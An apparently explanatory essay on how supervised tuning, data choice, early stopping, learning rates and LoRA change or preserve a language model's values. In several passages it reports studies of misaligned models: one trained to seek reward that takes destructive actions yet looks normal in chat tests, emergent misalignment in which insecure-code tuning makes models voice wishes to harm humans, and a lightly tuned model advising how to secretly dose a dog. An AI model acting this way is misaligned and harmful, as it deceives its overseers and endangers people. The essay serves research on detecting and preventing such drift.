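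### Endorsing a value and acting on it

In conversation, the model that had switched to profit was hard to tell from the one that followed the charter. Baines and colleagues quizzed both models on the charter's clauses and asked how they would choose a crew. They also asked about similar decisions elsewhere, such as how to break a tie between two equally qualified nurses, and posed general dilemmas in which following a rule would cost more money. In one of these, a fairness policy entitles a supplier to the next order, but another supplier is cheaper. The two models scored nearly the same on all of these questions.

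Baines and colleagues compare this with an Anthropic experiment in which researchers deliberately trained a model to seek reward. The model took destructive actions to get reward, but in chat tests it was indistinguishable from a reference model.

Other tests suggest that the model kept some of the charter motive in the job itself. The ship required by the charter cost on average about 1.5 times as much as the cheapest one. The model tuned only on ambiguous examples followed the charter whatever the extra cost. After tuning on the 164 profit examples, the model followed it less often as the extra cost rose, as a model with a weak preference for the charter would.

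Reminders in the prompt did not restore the motive in the 27-billion-parameter model. Baines and colleagues tried adding a line that told the model to act as a dispatcher, or one that named the charter and told the model to follow it, and neither had a significant effect. Charter choices rose only when the prompt spelled out the rules. A model with no planted motive could also follow rules in its prompt, so this rise is not evidence that the motive had returned.

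One explanation is that the tuning examples taught a rule for one job without changing the model's wider disposition. Another is that midtraining taught the model what to say about the charter, but this never had much influence on its actions without the examples. To choose between these explanations, researchers would need to have the model do a similar job, such as assigning nurses to shifts with different costs, rather than just ask for its opinion. Either way, a developer who wants a value to survive in some task has to test it in that task.

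### What the examples leave out

Tuning data can also weaken a disposition that no example contradicts. Midtraining only partly made up for the lack of dispatch examples demonstrating two of the charter clauses. In a second experiment, Baines and colleagues wrote documents about "Python 4", an invented version of Python with eight odd rules, and then tuned the models on up to 1,024 examples that demonstrated four of them. The models followed those four rules more often after tuning, but at every model size they followed the other four, such as writing AND in capital letters, less often than before.

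Baines and colleagues found this surprising. A model might reasonably infer from hundreds of programs without a feature that the language lacks it, although it could also have reverted to habits from real Python.

SFT on Magicoder did not lower the ANIMA score, even though programming tasks have little to do with animals. This casts doubt on Seawell and colleagues' view that helpfulness training puts at risk any value missing from its data. A value's absence from the data probably matters most where a model with that value would have mentioned it. Ignoring the animals in an answer about pest control suggests something about the speaker's values, but leaving them out of a sorting function does not.

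### Overlap between the data and the value

Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models*, put a related idea into mathematics. They consider a model that learns a new task while still training on some older data, and bound how far it falls short on the new task:

$$G_{\text{new}} \le \lambda \sum_{x \in A \cap B} \hat D(x)\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\hat\mu(x)\,\|\,\mu_f(x)\big)$$

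Here $A \cap B$ is the set of prompts that occur in both the old and the new data, $\hat D(x)$ is the frequency of prompt $x$ in the old data, and $\lambda$ is the weight on the old data. The KL divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how much the old answers $\hat\mu(x)$ differ from the new ones $\mu_f(x)$. The two goals conflict only where the datasets give different answers to the same prompt. If the datasets share no prompts, the bound is zero.

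Seawell and colleagues cite this work as showing that tuning on code does the least damage to safety, but in the experiment code had the smallest shortfall on the *new* task. The corresponding bound for the old behaviour has no term for shared prompts. *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* (Hsiung, Pang and colleagues, 2025) offers more direct support. It reports that harmless tuning data did more damage to a model's safety training when the safety examples resembled that data.

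Similarity of subject is an unreliable guide, though. The insecure code that made models express a wish to harm humans was also code. A better measure would be the direction in which an example pushes the model. If $s$ is a score for some disposition and $L_i$ is the loss on example $i$, then one small step of gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ changes the score by approximately

$$\Delta s \approx -\eta\, \nabla_\theta s \cdot \nabla_\theta L_i$$

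When the two gradients are at right angles, their dot product is zero and the step doesn't change the disposition. Over a whole dataset, pushes in the same direction add up, while opposing ones cancel. This explains how 164 consistent examples can outweigh 8,028 that favour neither motive. It also explains why code on an unrelated subject can be harmless or harmful, depending on what it implies about its author.

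Computing these gradients for every example and value takes a lot of compute, so researchers usually look for the overlap in the model's internal activity. Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced "persona vectors" for this purpose in 2025. These are trait directions of the kind Moskvoretskii and colleagues used for steering. According to Seawell and colleagues' summary of the persona vector work, tuning shifts a model predictably along these directions, and the shift is larger when the data resembles the trait.

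*Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) describes a way to track whether a model drifts along seven traits, including honesty and power-seeking, during tuning. For each trait, the method combines 30 questions with each of five system prompts that call for the trait and five that call for its opposite. It records the model's internal state at the last token of each prompt, before the model answers, and averages the 150 states from each set. The difference between the two averages is the trait's direction. The method tests steering at different layers and chooses the one where it has the most effect without making the text incoherent. During tuning, it runs 115 neutral prompts through every checkpoint and records the average state, which shows whether the model is drifting along any of the directions.

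Seawell and colleagues did not measure any directions in their models. Overlap is a plausible explanation for the difference between Dolly and Magicoder, but nobody has tested it on that pair.

### Predicting how Olmo's values would move

*Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*, by Sun, Conmy and Engels, tested the idea on the real training data of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Instruct. They gave each checkpoint requests that set two values against each other without naming them, had a judge model decide which value each answer favoured, and used the results to rank 265 values.

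The ranking changed most during the second round of SFT, which teaches the Instruct model to chat, and during DPO. It changed less during the earlier SFT round on reasoning traces, and least during reinforcement learning. Safety-related values rose during SFT, then fell during DPO. A developer who compared only the first and last checkpoints would miss much of these changes.

Sun and colleagues then tried to predict the changes during DPO from the preference data alone. For each pair, they took the difference between the model's internal state on the preferred response $y^+$ and on the rejected response $y^-$. They averaged these differences and projected the result onto the direction for each value:

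$$\text{predicted shift}_v = \mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y^+,\,y^-)}\big[h(x,y^+) - h(x,y^-)\big]\cdot v$$

Here $h$ is the internal state and $v$ is the value's direction. The shifts predicted without any training had a rank correlation of 0.741 with the real ones. A rank correlation shows which values will gain on others, but not by how much.

Most of the real change happened because Olmo refused fewer requests after DPO, and a model expresses many of the safety-related values by refusing. Sun and colleagues think their method probably detected this one shift rather than 265 separate ones. Knowing in advance that a preference set will make a model more compliant is still useful, especially when the developers didn't intend that. But the result is much weaker evidence that the method could predict the loss of a particular moral view.

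The method made a wrong prediction for one preference set about harmlessness. The preferred responses were safer than the rejected ones, so the method predicted a safer model. But both kinds of response were less safe than what Olmo would have written itself, and training made the model less safe. Comparing the responses with each other is not enough when they all differ from the model's own responses in the same direction.

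Reinforcement learning needs a different calculation, because the model generates its own training text. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses the Price equation, which biologists use to calculate how selection changes the average of a trait in a population. If answers that show a trait tend to earn higher rewards, the trait spreads even if nothing rewards it directly. Predicted and measured changes correlated at 0.9993. Each prediction covered the change from one checkpoint to the next and used fresh answers, so the predictions explain a run as it happens but do not forecast it from the prompts.

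In *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behavior*, Arora, Schluter and colleagues (2026) tuned models on preference data selected for 15 values, one at a time. Training for one value also brought out related values and sometimes contrasting ones, and training for any of the values made the models more validating and sycophantic. Testing only the value one wants to preserve would miss these side effects.

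### Screening a tuning set for hidden stances

These studies suggest a way to check tuning data before training. The developer first lists the dispositions that should survive, along with closely related ones. For each disposition, the developer then extracts a direction from the model before tuning and confirms by steering that the direction affects behaviour.

The next step is to score the examples. For SFT, the usual method is to let the model write its own response to each prompt, subtract its internal state on that response from its state on the response in the data, and project the difference onto each direction. The average over the dataset is hard to interpret alone, because almost any data may overlap somewhat with a given direction. Comparing several values, or several datasets on one value, is safer. Sun and colleagues got similar predictions from only 1% of the data, so a first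 check takes little compute.

In the dispatch examples, 98% of the data was neutral and the remaining 2% decided the outcome, so an average would have been a poor guide. To find such cases, a developer has to score every example and read the most extreme ones in both directions. Even careful reading can miss them, because an answer that assigns a crew to a trade run contains no opinion and favours profit only in relation to the prices and records in the prompt. For decisions like this, the developer can work out which choice fits each value and count the examples that agree, disagree or fit both. The number that disagree matters more than their share of the whole set.

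Scoring by internal states is weakest for base models, where developers would most like to use it. A base model's own response may be a rambling continuation, so the difference between it and a tidy answer will mostly reflect format. A developer could avoid this by having a language model rewrite each response with the opposite stance but the same length and layout, then measuring the difference between the two versions. For stances that are visible in the text, simpler tools may be enough. In Sun and colleagues' tests of SFT, comparing the texts with a separate embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers representing its meaning, worked better than using the tuned model's internal states. The embedding method failed on a set of buggy code, where tuning lowered some safety-related values although the prompts looked harmless.

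Some traits may leave no visible trace. In "subliminal learning", a model picks up a trait of the model that wrote its training data, even when the text has nothing to do with the trait. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) proposes a way to find such a trait without knowing what it is. One teacher model generates several datasets on different tasks, and the developer tunes a fresh copy of the same base model on each. If $\Delta_j$ is the change in the weights from dataset $j$, then the inconsistency of a direction $v$ is

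$$\rho(v) = \frac{\operatorname{Var}_j(v \cdot \Delta_j)}{\big(\operatorname{mean}_j (v \cdot \Delta_j)\big)^2}$$

Skills should vary between datasets and have a high $\rho$, while a trait that appears in everything the teacher writes should have a low $\rho$. The teacher's style and layout habits would presumably have a low $\rho$ too, so a developer would still have to find out what each consistent direction does.

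The last check is a short trial run with a control, because traits can shift even when the tuning data contains no preference about them. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) tracked how often models named particular animals during neutral tuning. The more probable an animal was at the start, the more its probability fluctuated, with correlations of 0.83 and 0.87 in two settings. A planted value that starts out strong may therefore fluctuate even if the data contains no stance on it. Training a second copy on neutral data of the same size and format shows how much fluctuation to expect, and only a shift well beyond that is evidence of a hidden stance in the data.

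## How few examples are enough and when to stop

A base model starts to answer like an assistant after far less tuning than developers normally give it. If its stances change only later, a developer could stop tuning before they do. There is good evidence that models learn to converse after little tuning, but much less evidence that their stances change later.

### From a thousand examples to three

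The best-known demonstration is *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023), which tuned a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on 1,000 examples (about 750,000 tokens). Three quarters of the examples came from web forums and how-to articles, and the researchers wrote most of the rest. Human raters found the tuned model's answers as good as GPT-4's or better in 43% of comparisons, and tended to prefer them to answers from the same base model tuned on Alpaca's 52,000 examples. The researchers argued from these results that tuning mainly teaches a model which format to use with people, which they called the superficial alignment hypothesis.

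The figure of 1,000 examples understates the amount of training. The run made 15 passes through the data, and the researchers picked a checkpoint by hand from between the fifth and tenth passes. By then the model had trained on 5,000 to 10,000 examples, counting repeats, in roughly 160 to 310 steps. A 7-billion-parameter model needed 2,000 examples to train stably. Increasing the number of examples up to 16-fold did not improve that model's helpfulness score, but more varied prompts and better responses did.

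In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) introduced URIAL, which puts some rules and three sample answers before the user's question without changing the model's weights. To justify this method, they had the chat version of Llama 2 write responses and checked how highly the base model ranked each token. On average, the chat version's token was the base model's first choice at 77.7% of positions and among its top three at 92.2%. The lower-ranked tokens were mostly stylistic, such as "Thank" and "However", or the beginnings of refusals.

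These percentages are weak evidence that opinions survive tuning. At each position, the base model was given everything the chat version had written so far. After "As an AI language model, I don't have", almost any model will predict the same continuation, so a response can depart from the base model's view with only a few shifted tokens. An answer often changes direction at words like "However" and "cannot".

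*Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (Zhao, Andriushchenko et al., 2024) tests URIAL on MT-Bench, where a judge model scores the answers to a question and a follow-up out of 10.

| Model | First answer, prompted | First answer, tuned | Second answer, prompted | Second answer, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 7.49 | 7.31 | 5.86 | 6.39 |
| Llama 3 8B | 6.84 | 8.29 | 4.65 | 7.42 |
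| Llama 3 70B | 7.71 | 8.96 | 5.09 | 8.51 |
| GPT-4 | 7.96 | 8.96 | 5.04 | 9.03 |

Prompting matched the developers' tuning on first answers for only two of the nine models, and Lin and colleagues had already tested both. When the researchers tuned models themselves on small, high-quality datasets, prompting and tuning with the same number of examples gave first answers of nearly equal quality, but tuning gave much better second answers.

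The sampling settings also accounted for much of URIAL's success. When the software always chose the most probable token and penalised repetition, the base version of Mistral 7B v0.2 scored 6.61 on first answers without any examples and 7.00 with URIAL. This is useful for measuring a base model's dispositions, because examples can suggest a stance to the model. One of URIAL's, for instance, explains how a detective can obtain a confession without violating the suspect's rights. A researcher could leave out the examples and reduce the randomness instead, but this would show only the model's most likely answer and not how its answers vary.

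### What a small tuning set teaches

An, Kim and Kim (2024), in *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models*, removed the instructions from the tuning data. Their method, Response Tuning, trains on the responses alone:

$$L_{\text{RT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim D}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log P_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t})\right]$$

This is the SFT loss without the instruction $x$. The model never trains on a question paired with its answer, yet it can answer questions afterwards. After Llama 3.1 8B trained on LIMA's responses alone, human raters accepted 87% of its answers, compared with 93% after ordinary tuning on the same data and about 5% with no tuning. In direct comparisons, human raters called 82% of the pairs a tie, while GPT-4 favoured the ordinarily tuned model 60% of the time.

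So the base model could already connect questions with answers, and tuning mostly had to make answering its default. This supports the selection account, but it does not make Response Tuning safer for values, because the responses still contain all their opinions. An and colleagues note that the method could in theory use ordinary text with no paired instructions. A developer could then avoid importing another model's opinions by taking answer-like passages, such as advice columns, from the pretraining corpus, though the choice of passages would still favour some of the corpus's speakers over others.

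*Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx, 2024) confirmed that models learn format from few examples, but found that their reasoning continues to improve with more. On mathematics and multi-step questions, formatting errors had largely levelled off after 100 examples, while reasoning errors kept falling. Accuracy $P$ followed a power law in the number of examples $D$, $P \propto D^{1/b}$. A Llama 3 8B model tuned on LIMA's 1,000 examples solved 14.7% of school mathematics problems, while one tuned on 1,000 mathematics examples solved 46.5%. GPT-4o nevertheless preferred the LIMA model's responses in 84.4% of comparisons. A judge's preferences are therefore a poor measure of when a model has learned a task, although they may show when it has learned to sound like an assistant.

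Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, answer this criticism by making the required performance part of the hypothesis. They define the complexity of a task $T$ at performance $\delta$, given a model's weights $\theta$, as the length of the shortest program that reaches that performance using the model:

$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_{P}\,\{\text{len}(P) : \text{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta\}$$

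The program can contain a prompt, compressed tuning data or a set of weight changes. Nobody can compute the true minimum, so the researchers report the shortest programs they found. The base version of Olmo 3 32B solved 72.2% of the school mathematics problems with a program of 4,358 bits, about half a kilobyte. The 7-billion-parameter version needed about 25 million bits, or 3 megabytes, to reach its best score on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows checkable instructions such as word limits. After post-training, lengthening the program beyond about 10,000 bits made little further difference.

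Three megabytes is tiny next to a pretraining corpus, but it can hold more than enough information to change a model's values. Specifying a stance of support, neutrality or opposition on each of the 11 topics that Bhatia and colleagues tested takes only $11 \log_2 3 \approx 17$ bits.

### Early stopping, step by step

A stopping rule for values needs two measurements at every checkpoint, one of instruction following and one of the dispositions that the developer wants to keep. The procedure could run as follows:

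1. Score the base model on $m$ value questions, using a prompt that gets it to answer. Call the results $v_j(0)$.
2. Start tuning, and save checkpoints close together at first, for example after 8, 16, 32 and 64 steps.
3. At each checkpoint $k$, measure an instruction-following score $I_k$ and repeat the value questions to get $v_j(k)$.
4. Among the checkpoints that follow instructions well enough, keep the one whose values have moved least.

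With $\tau$ as the lowest acceptable instruction-following score, the rule is

$$k^* = \arg\min_{k\,:\,I_k \ge \tau}\; \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \big|v_j(k) - v_j(0)\big|$$

The absolute values stop a shift towards support on one question from cancelling a shift towards opposition on another. They also make random variation look like drift, and a second run of the base model can estimate how much. The lowest measured drift will be partly due to luck, so the developer should choose the checkpoint with one set of questions and report its drift on another. For a planted value, the gap between the model and a control model at the same step is a better criterion than drift from the base model.

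Developers more often stop when the loss on held-out tuning examples (the validation loss) stops falling. This loss is a poor guide to whether tuning has changed the model's values. The held-out responses come from the same source as the training responses and express the same opinions, so a model that adopts those opinions gets a lower validation loss. The loss is also insensitive to changes in a model's verdicts. Suppose one word in a 300-token response states the verdict, and tuning raises the probability of that word from 0.5 to 0.9. The average loss falls by $\ln(0.9/0.5)/300 \approx 0.002$, which would be hard to notice in a loss of around 1.

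Validation loss can be a bad guide to the quality of answers. When Zhou and colleagues tuned LIMA, perplexity (the exponential of the average loss) on held-out forum answers rose during training, which normally indicates overfitting. But the model's responses also improved, so they chose the checkpoint by reading answers to 50 development prompts.

*Becoming self-instruct* (2023) proposed an instruction-following score as the stopping signal instead. Its measure of opinion changed most steeply as that score levelled off. If this holds generally, waiting for several flat measurements to confirm the plateau would mean training through the steps in which opinions change most. A developer would do better to set an acceptable score in advance and stop when the model reaches it.

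### The spacing of checkpoints

Many developers save a checkpoint after each epoch, or pass through the data. The first checkpoint would come too late to capture the shift towards neutrality that Bhatia and colleagues measured as it happened. The drift time was 0.09 in a run of three epochs, so the shift was statistically complete after $0.09 \times 3 = 0.27$ epochs.

But that result does not rule out stopping even earlier. LIMA's 5,000 to 10,000 training examples, counting repeats, would fill only 39 to 78 of the WildChat run's larger batches. Multiplying learning rate by steps, ignoring the decline in learning rate during each run, gives 0.0016 to 0.0031 for LIMA and 0.010 for the first WildChat checkpoint. LIMA therefore became a usable assistant with less training than the WildChat model had received when Bhatia and colleagues first measured it. The smaller Llama may have learned to converse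 after 50 steps and turned neutral after 300, or it may have done both at once.

The data on planted compassion have a similar gap. Frequent checkpoints during the first few thousand examples would be easy to save and could settle whether there is a useful stopping point.

### Where stopping early has worked

The most extensive recent test concerns emergent misalignment, the broad misbehaviour that tuning on insecure code can cause. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, tuned 12 open models with 4 to 671 billion parameters on 5,400 coding examples. They trained one version of each model on insecure code and a control version on secure code, and repeated this with a second random seed. At each checkpoint, the models completed 240 neutral sentence openings, such as one about what they would do if someone betrayed them, and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored how aligned the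 completions were.

Only two of the 12 models became significantly more misaligned than their controls with both seeds, and three more did so with one. For each of these seven runs, the researchers found the last checkpoint at which the difference was not yet significant. By then, the model had learned on average 93% of what it would learn about writing insecure code. The figure was at least 90% in five runs, and 75% and 87% in the other two.

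The right stopping point ranged from step 8 to step 36 of about 40. For one Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters, it was step 24 with one seed and step 12 with the other. A developer therefore cannot reuse a step count from someone else's run, or even from an earlier run of the same model.

"Not significant" is also a lenient standard, because with a smaller test, fewer differences would have been significant and later checkpoints would have passed. A safer way to preserve a value would be to set the largest acceptable drift in advance and require the whole confidence interval to lie below it.

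Stopping early worked less well when the tuning data was close to the behaviour under test. Schreiber and Goldstein also tuned the 12 models on reckless medical advice, and all of them became misaligned early, after 38.6% of training on average. No checkpoint avoided misalignment and kept at least 90% of the task. Truthfulness usually lasted longer, but two of the 13 runs that lost it after tuning on code did so before learning a tenth of the task.

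On contested questions, ordinary instruction tuning probably resembles the medical case. If half the answers about abortion in a dataset begin with a disclaimer, the model learns the disclaimer as part of the task, and no checkpoint will separate the two. Early stopping is more likely to preserve values that the data rarely addresses.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found less room for a good compromise between training loss and alignment. In most of their runs, misalignment rose steadily as the loss fell. They also tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on risky financial advice using 29 different learning-rate schedules, and none combined a similar or lower loss with better alignment.

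The two studies are compatible. A model's skill at a task can level off while its training loss continues to fall, so stopping early may lose little skill. The financial data is also closer to the test questions than code is. Neither study started from ordinary instruction data, and most of the models had already been through post-training, so both tested how long an assistant's good behaviour lasts rather than how long a base model's values do.

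Tuning still needs a stopping point when a safeguard is added. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) describes a method that penalises changes in selected internal features linked to misalignment. The method worked for one epoch, but misalignment eventually returned when training continued.

### Early warning signs

A developer might watch for a trait that changes first instead of measuring every value. In *Emergent Misalignment*, presented at an ICLR workshop, Park, Chauhan and Liu (2026) tracked two traits in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 assistant as they tuned it on medical or mathematical data with no errors, mild errors or strong errors. They saved a checkpoint every two steps. On the flawed medical data, the score for making up facts jumped from step 2, while the score for malicious answers began to rise at steps 14 to 16.

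Park and colleagues describe a lead of 18 to 22 checkpoints, which would be 36 to 44 steps. That does not fit the onsets they report, which are only 12 to 14 steps apart. Even a lead of 12 to 14 steps would help a developer who tests every few steps, but not one who tests every hundred.

In mathematics, the warning would have been false, because made-up facts became common there too, scoring above 60 out of 100, while malicious answers stayed below 1. The researchers also did not try stopping a run when the warning appeared. No comparable early sign is known for moral or political stances. The rate of stock phrases such as "I don't have personal opinions" would be easy to track, but it may rise at the same time as neutrality rather than before it.

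### Learning rate, batch size and averaged weights

How much a model changes in a given number of steps depends on the optimisation settings. Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, tuned Llama 2 7B Chat on Dolly. With the original settings, the tuned model complied with 16% of harmful requests. After they searched over learning rates, batch sizes and the number of batches combined into each update, the rate fell to 4.6%, and the MT-Bench score rose from 4.46 to 4.89.

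Lower learning rates and larger batches generally helped, but fewer epochs did not always. At a learning rate of $2 \times 10^{-5}$, more epochs reduced harmful responses from 15.6% to 8.6% without making the model less useful. The choice of data had a larger effect than any of these settings. After tuning on 15,000 examples from another dataset, ORCA, the model complied with none of the harmful requests and scored 4.83 on MT-Bench.

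When a developer can't inspect a closed model's checkpoints, the learning rate may be the only available control. Schreiber and Goldstein tuned GPT-4o on insecure code at 3% of the default rate. The model kept 97.7% of its task performance, and the alignment gap between it and the control model shrank from 2.38 points to 0.56.

The results of Luo and colleagues suggest that a developer who uses a tenth of the learning rate for ten times as many steps would get the same shift in behaviour, but only $\sqrt{10}/10 \approx 0.32$ times the random damage to representations, because that damage grows with the square root of the number of steps. The model would still adopt a stance that the data consistently favours. However, the slower run leaves more steps in which to catch the change, and the old stance may be easier to recover.

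Kim and colleagues also average the weights during training. If $\theta_t$ stands for the weights after step $t$, they keep a running average

$$\bar\theta_t = \eta\,\bar\theta_{t-1} + (1-\eta)\,\theta_t$$

With $\eta = 0.25$, harmful responses to the Dolly-tuned model fell to 2.7%, at an MT-Bench score of 4.33. With $\eta = 0.4$ they disappeared, but the score dropped to 3.29. (Elsewhere the paper gives the main setting as 0.1.)

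The formula doesn't explain such large effects. The original weights contribute $\eta^t$ to the average after $t$ steps, and $0.25^{5}$ is already below 0.001. When the contribution of earlier weights shrinks this fast, the average should be nearly identical to the latest weights. Either the software does something that isn't in the formula, or the improvement has another cause. To hold a model near its starting point by averaging, a developer would need $\eta$ very close to 1. With $\eta = 0.999$, the original weights would still make up 37% of the average after 1,000 steps.

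The optimiser, the algorithm that turns gradients into weight changes, may matter as well. Jason reports in a LessWrong post about work with Patrick Leask and Lev McKinney that optimisers which concentrate the change in a few directions cause more emergent misalignment. The post also reports that model size barely matters, whereas Schreiber and Goldstein found a correlation of 0.67 between size and misalignment. They used settings chosen separately for each model, which could explain some of that correlation.

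All these experiments on settings started from models with safety training, so staying near the starting point preserved refusals. A base model has few refusals to preserve, but the same settings should help keep its other dispositions, including unwanted ones. None of these studies measured those dispositions.

### The costs of light tuning

LIMA was weakest in longer conversations. In six of ten test conversations, it failed to follow the prompt within three exchanges. Zhou and colleagues then added 30 example dialogues and tuned the base model again. The share of excellent replies rose from 45% to 76%, and failures fell from 15 in 42 replies to 1 in 46. Longer examples can also help when a model is prompted instead of tuned. When Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues extended URIAL's examples to two exchanges, Llama 3.1 8B's score on second answers rose from 5.31 to 6.44, although Mistral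 7B v0.2 gained only 0.13.

Refusals were unreliable too. LIMA's training data included 13 examples with harmful or malicious prompts. The model responded safely to 24 of 30 sensitive test prompts, but to only 6 of the 10 among them with malicious intent. It tended to miss intentions that the user did not state outright. When one user wanted to slip something "that will look natural" into a neighbour's dog's food to stop it barking, the model recommended an antihistamine and began giving dosing guidelines. An and colleagues added 100 to 500 refusals to LIMA's data, each naming the policy behind it. Models trained on the responses without the instructions then refused unsafe requests nearly as often as models trained on instruction-response pairs.

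Light tuning also leaves answers less reliable from one attempt to the next. Zhou and colleagues warn that an unlucky sample or an adversarial prompt can often produce a weak response from LIMA. Researchers studying a corpus's outlook therefore need to ask each question many times.

A developer can fix a model's behaviour in long conversations with a few dozen dialogues on neutral subjects such as cooking or travel. Refusals are harder to add without changing values, because each one expresses a judgement about what is harmful. The antihistamine answer is a failure in a commercial assistant, but a historian studying attitudes to animals might want to know whether its indifference came from the corpus. A model trained to refuse would no longer give the answer the historian wants to study.

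## LoRA and other limits on how far the weights move

A developer who wants to limit drift without stopping training early can restrict how the weights change. The usual method is low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which developers mostly choose because it saves memory. Some researchers also expected it to keep a tuned model close to its base model because it trains so few parameters.

### How LoRA works

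A language model consists largely of weight matrices. A matrix $W_0$ with $m$ rows and $n$ columns turns a list of $n$ numbers, $x$, into a list of $m$ numbers, $W_0x$. Full tuning can change every entry of $W_0$. LoRA leaves $W_0$ frozen and learns a correction to it:

$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

$A$ has $r$ rows and $n$ columns, and $B$ has $m$ rows and $r$ columns. The number $r$ is the rank, usually far smaller than $m$ or $n$, and $\alpha$ is a constant that scales the correction. Training goes as follows:

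1. Fill $A$ with random numbers and $B$ with zeros. $BA$ is then zero, so the model starts out identical to the original.
2. For each batch, compute $W_0x + \frac{\alpha}{r}B(Ax)$. $A$ reduces the input to $r$ numbers, and $B$ turns these into a change in the output.
3. Update $A$ and $B$ to lower the loss.
4. At the end, add the correction to $W_0$, or store it separately so that it can be switched off.

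For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix at rank 16, LoRA trains $2 \times 4{,}096 \times 16 = 131{,}072$ parameters, or 0.78% of the 16.8 million in the full matrix.

The rank limits how many directions the weights can change in, but not how far they move. At rank 1 the correction is $c\,uv^\top$, which responds to one feature of the input ($v$) and pushes the output along one direction ($u$), but $c$ can be any number. Suppose a base model supports some policy with log-odds of +2 (a probability of 88%). A correction that contributes −4 whenever the policy comes up brings the log-odds to −2 and the probability to 12%. A rank-1 correction can therefore reverse the stance, just as adding one direction to a model's internal state can steer a trait.

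A low-rank correction also has more than enough capacity to store opinions. A rank-1 correction to all the weight matrices of Llama 3.1 8B has about 3 million trainable numbers, according to *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), a set of experiments by the AI company Thinking Machines. Specifying a stance on each of Bhatia and colleagues' 11 topics takes about 17 bits. *Geometry of Values* (2026) describes using LoRA to train small Llama models to favor a chosen side in ethical conflicts. The tuned models' answers matched that side on more than 90% of questions written by people, although the training questions were synthetic.

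### Rank, scaling, learning rate and layers

Rank has almost no effect at the start of training. The product $\frac{1}{r}BA$ is an average of $r$ rank-1 pieces, and each piece has the same expected first update, so the expected first update of the whole doesn't depend on $r$. Thinking Machines found early learning curves so similar across ranks that they suspected a bug. The curves separate later, when a low-rank correction runs out of capacity and learning slows. In Bhatia and colleagues' full-tuning runs, many stances shifted within the first tenth of training. If stances shift as early under LoRA, choosing rank 16 over rank 256 will do little to prevent the shift.

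The size of the first weight updates in LoRA is proportional to the product of the scaling constant and the learning rate. The best learning rate for LoRA was about ten times the best one for full tuning. A developer who switches to LoRA and raises the learning rate accordingly therefore loses some of LoRA's limit on how far the weights move. The weights may still move less overall than in full tuning. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that in reinforcement learning, LoRA changed them about a seventh as much.

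Developers also choose which layers to adapt. Attention layers move information between tokens, while multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers process each token separately and hold most of the parameters. Adapting only the attention layers gave worse results than adapting only the MLP layers, even with about the same number of trainable parameters, and adapting both was no better than adapting the MLP layers alone. Developers usually don't adapt the layers that convert tokens to numbers and back. These results don't identify any layers that a developer could freeze to protect a value. Leaving out the MLP layers slows all learning, including learning to follow instructions.

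### What LoRA does to skills

The belief that LoRA protects a model from forgetting comes largely from *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, by Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024). They tuned Llama 2 7B on programming or mathematics and measured forgetting by the model's average score on three tests of common sense and school science. After tuning on code instructions, the fully tuned model scored 0.414 and a rank-64 LoRA model 0.509.

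LoRA forgot less partly because it learned less. After four passes through the code data, the rank-16 and rank-64 models solved 36% and 42% of the test problems, while full tuning reached 50% at its best. The rank-256 model also reached 50% and still forgot less than full tuning. In mathematics, full tuning gave a slightly better balance between learning and forgetting. Biderman and colleagues also tuned models on a general mixture of instructions and conversations, which is closer to ordinary instruction tuning. On that mixture, LoRA matched full tuning in chat quality even at low ranks, and forgot less after six passes.

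Thinking Machines then showed that LoRA doesn't always learn less than full tuning. With a suitable learning rate, enough rank and corrections in all layers, it reached about the same loss on typical instruction data. They did not measure forgetting, but a LoRA model that predicts the responses as well as a fully tuned one has probably learned many of the same opinions from them. Equal loss doesn't prove this, because a model's verdicts can change with little effect on the loss.

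Two models can perform a task equally well and still differ in how their weights changed. Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, compared the changes by writing each weight matrix as a sum of simple parts:

$$W = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^\top$$

Each part of a weight matrix responds to an input direction $v_i$, writes to an output direction $u_i$ and has strength $\sigma_i$. Full tuning slightly adjusted the strongest parts of the original matrix. LoRA added strong new parts whose directions resembled none of the old ones. The researchers call these new parts intruder dimensions.

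These new parts caused much of the forgetting. In a Llama 2 model tuned on mathematics, Shuttleworth and colleagues reduced the strongest new part in each matrix to 30% of its strength. Forgetting fell by a third, while accuracy on the task dropped by only 0.1%. Weakening original parts of similar strength instead made forgetting worse.

LoRA usually forgot less than full tuning in their tests, but not at high learning rates. It also did worse when they tuned a small model on six tasks in a row, because each task added its own intruders. This is a concern because post-training has several stages. The evidence conflicts, though. *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports average forgetting of 19.9% with full tuning and 0.6% with LoRA over a series of tasks. However, the LoRA model ended with lower average accuracy, 59.5%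 against 64.5%.

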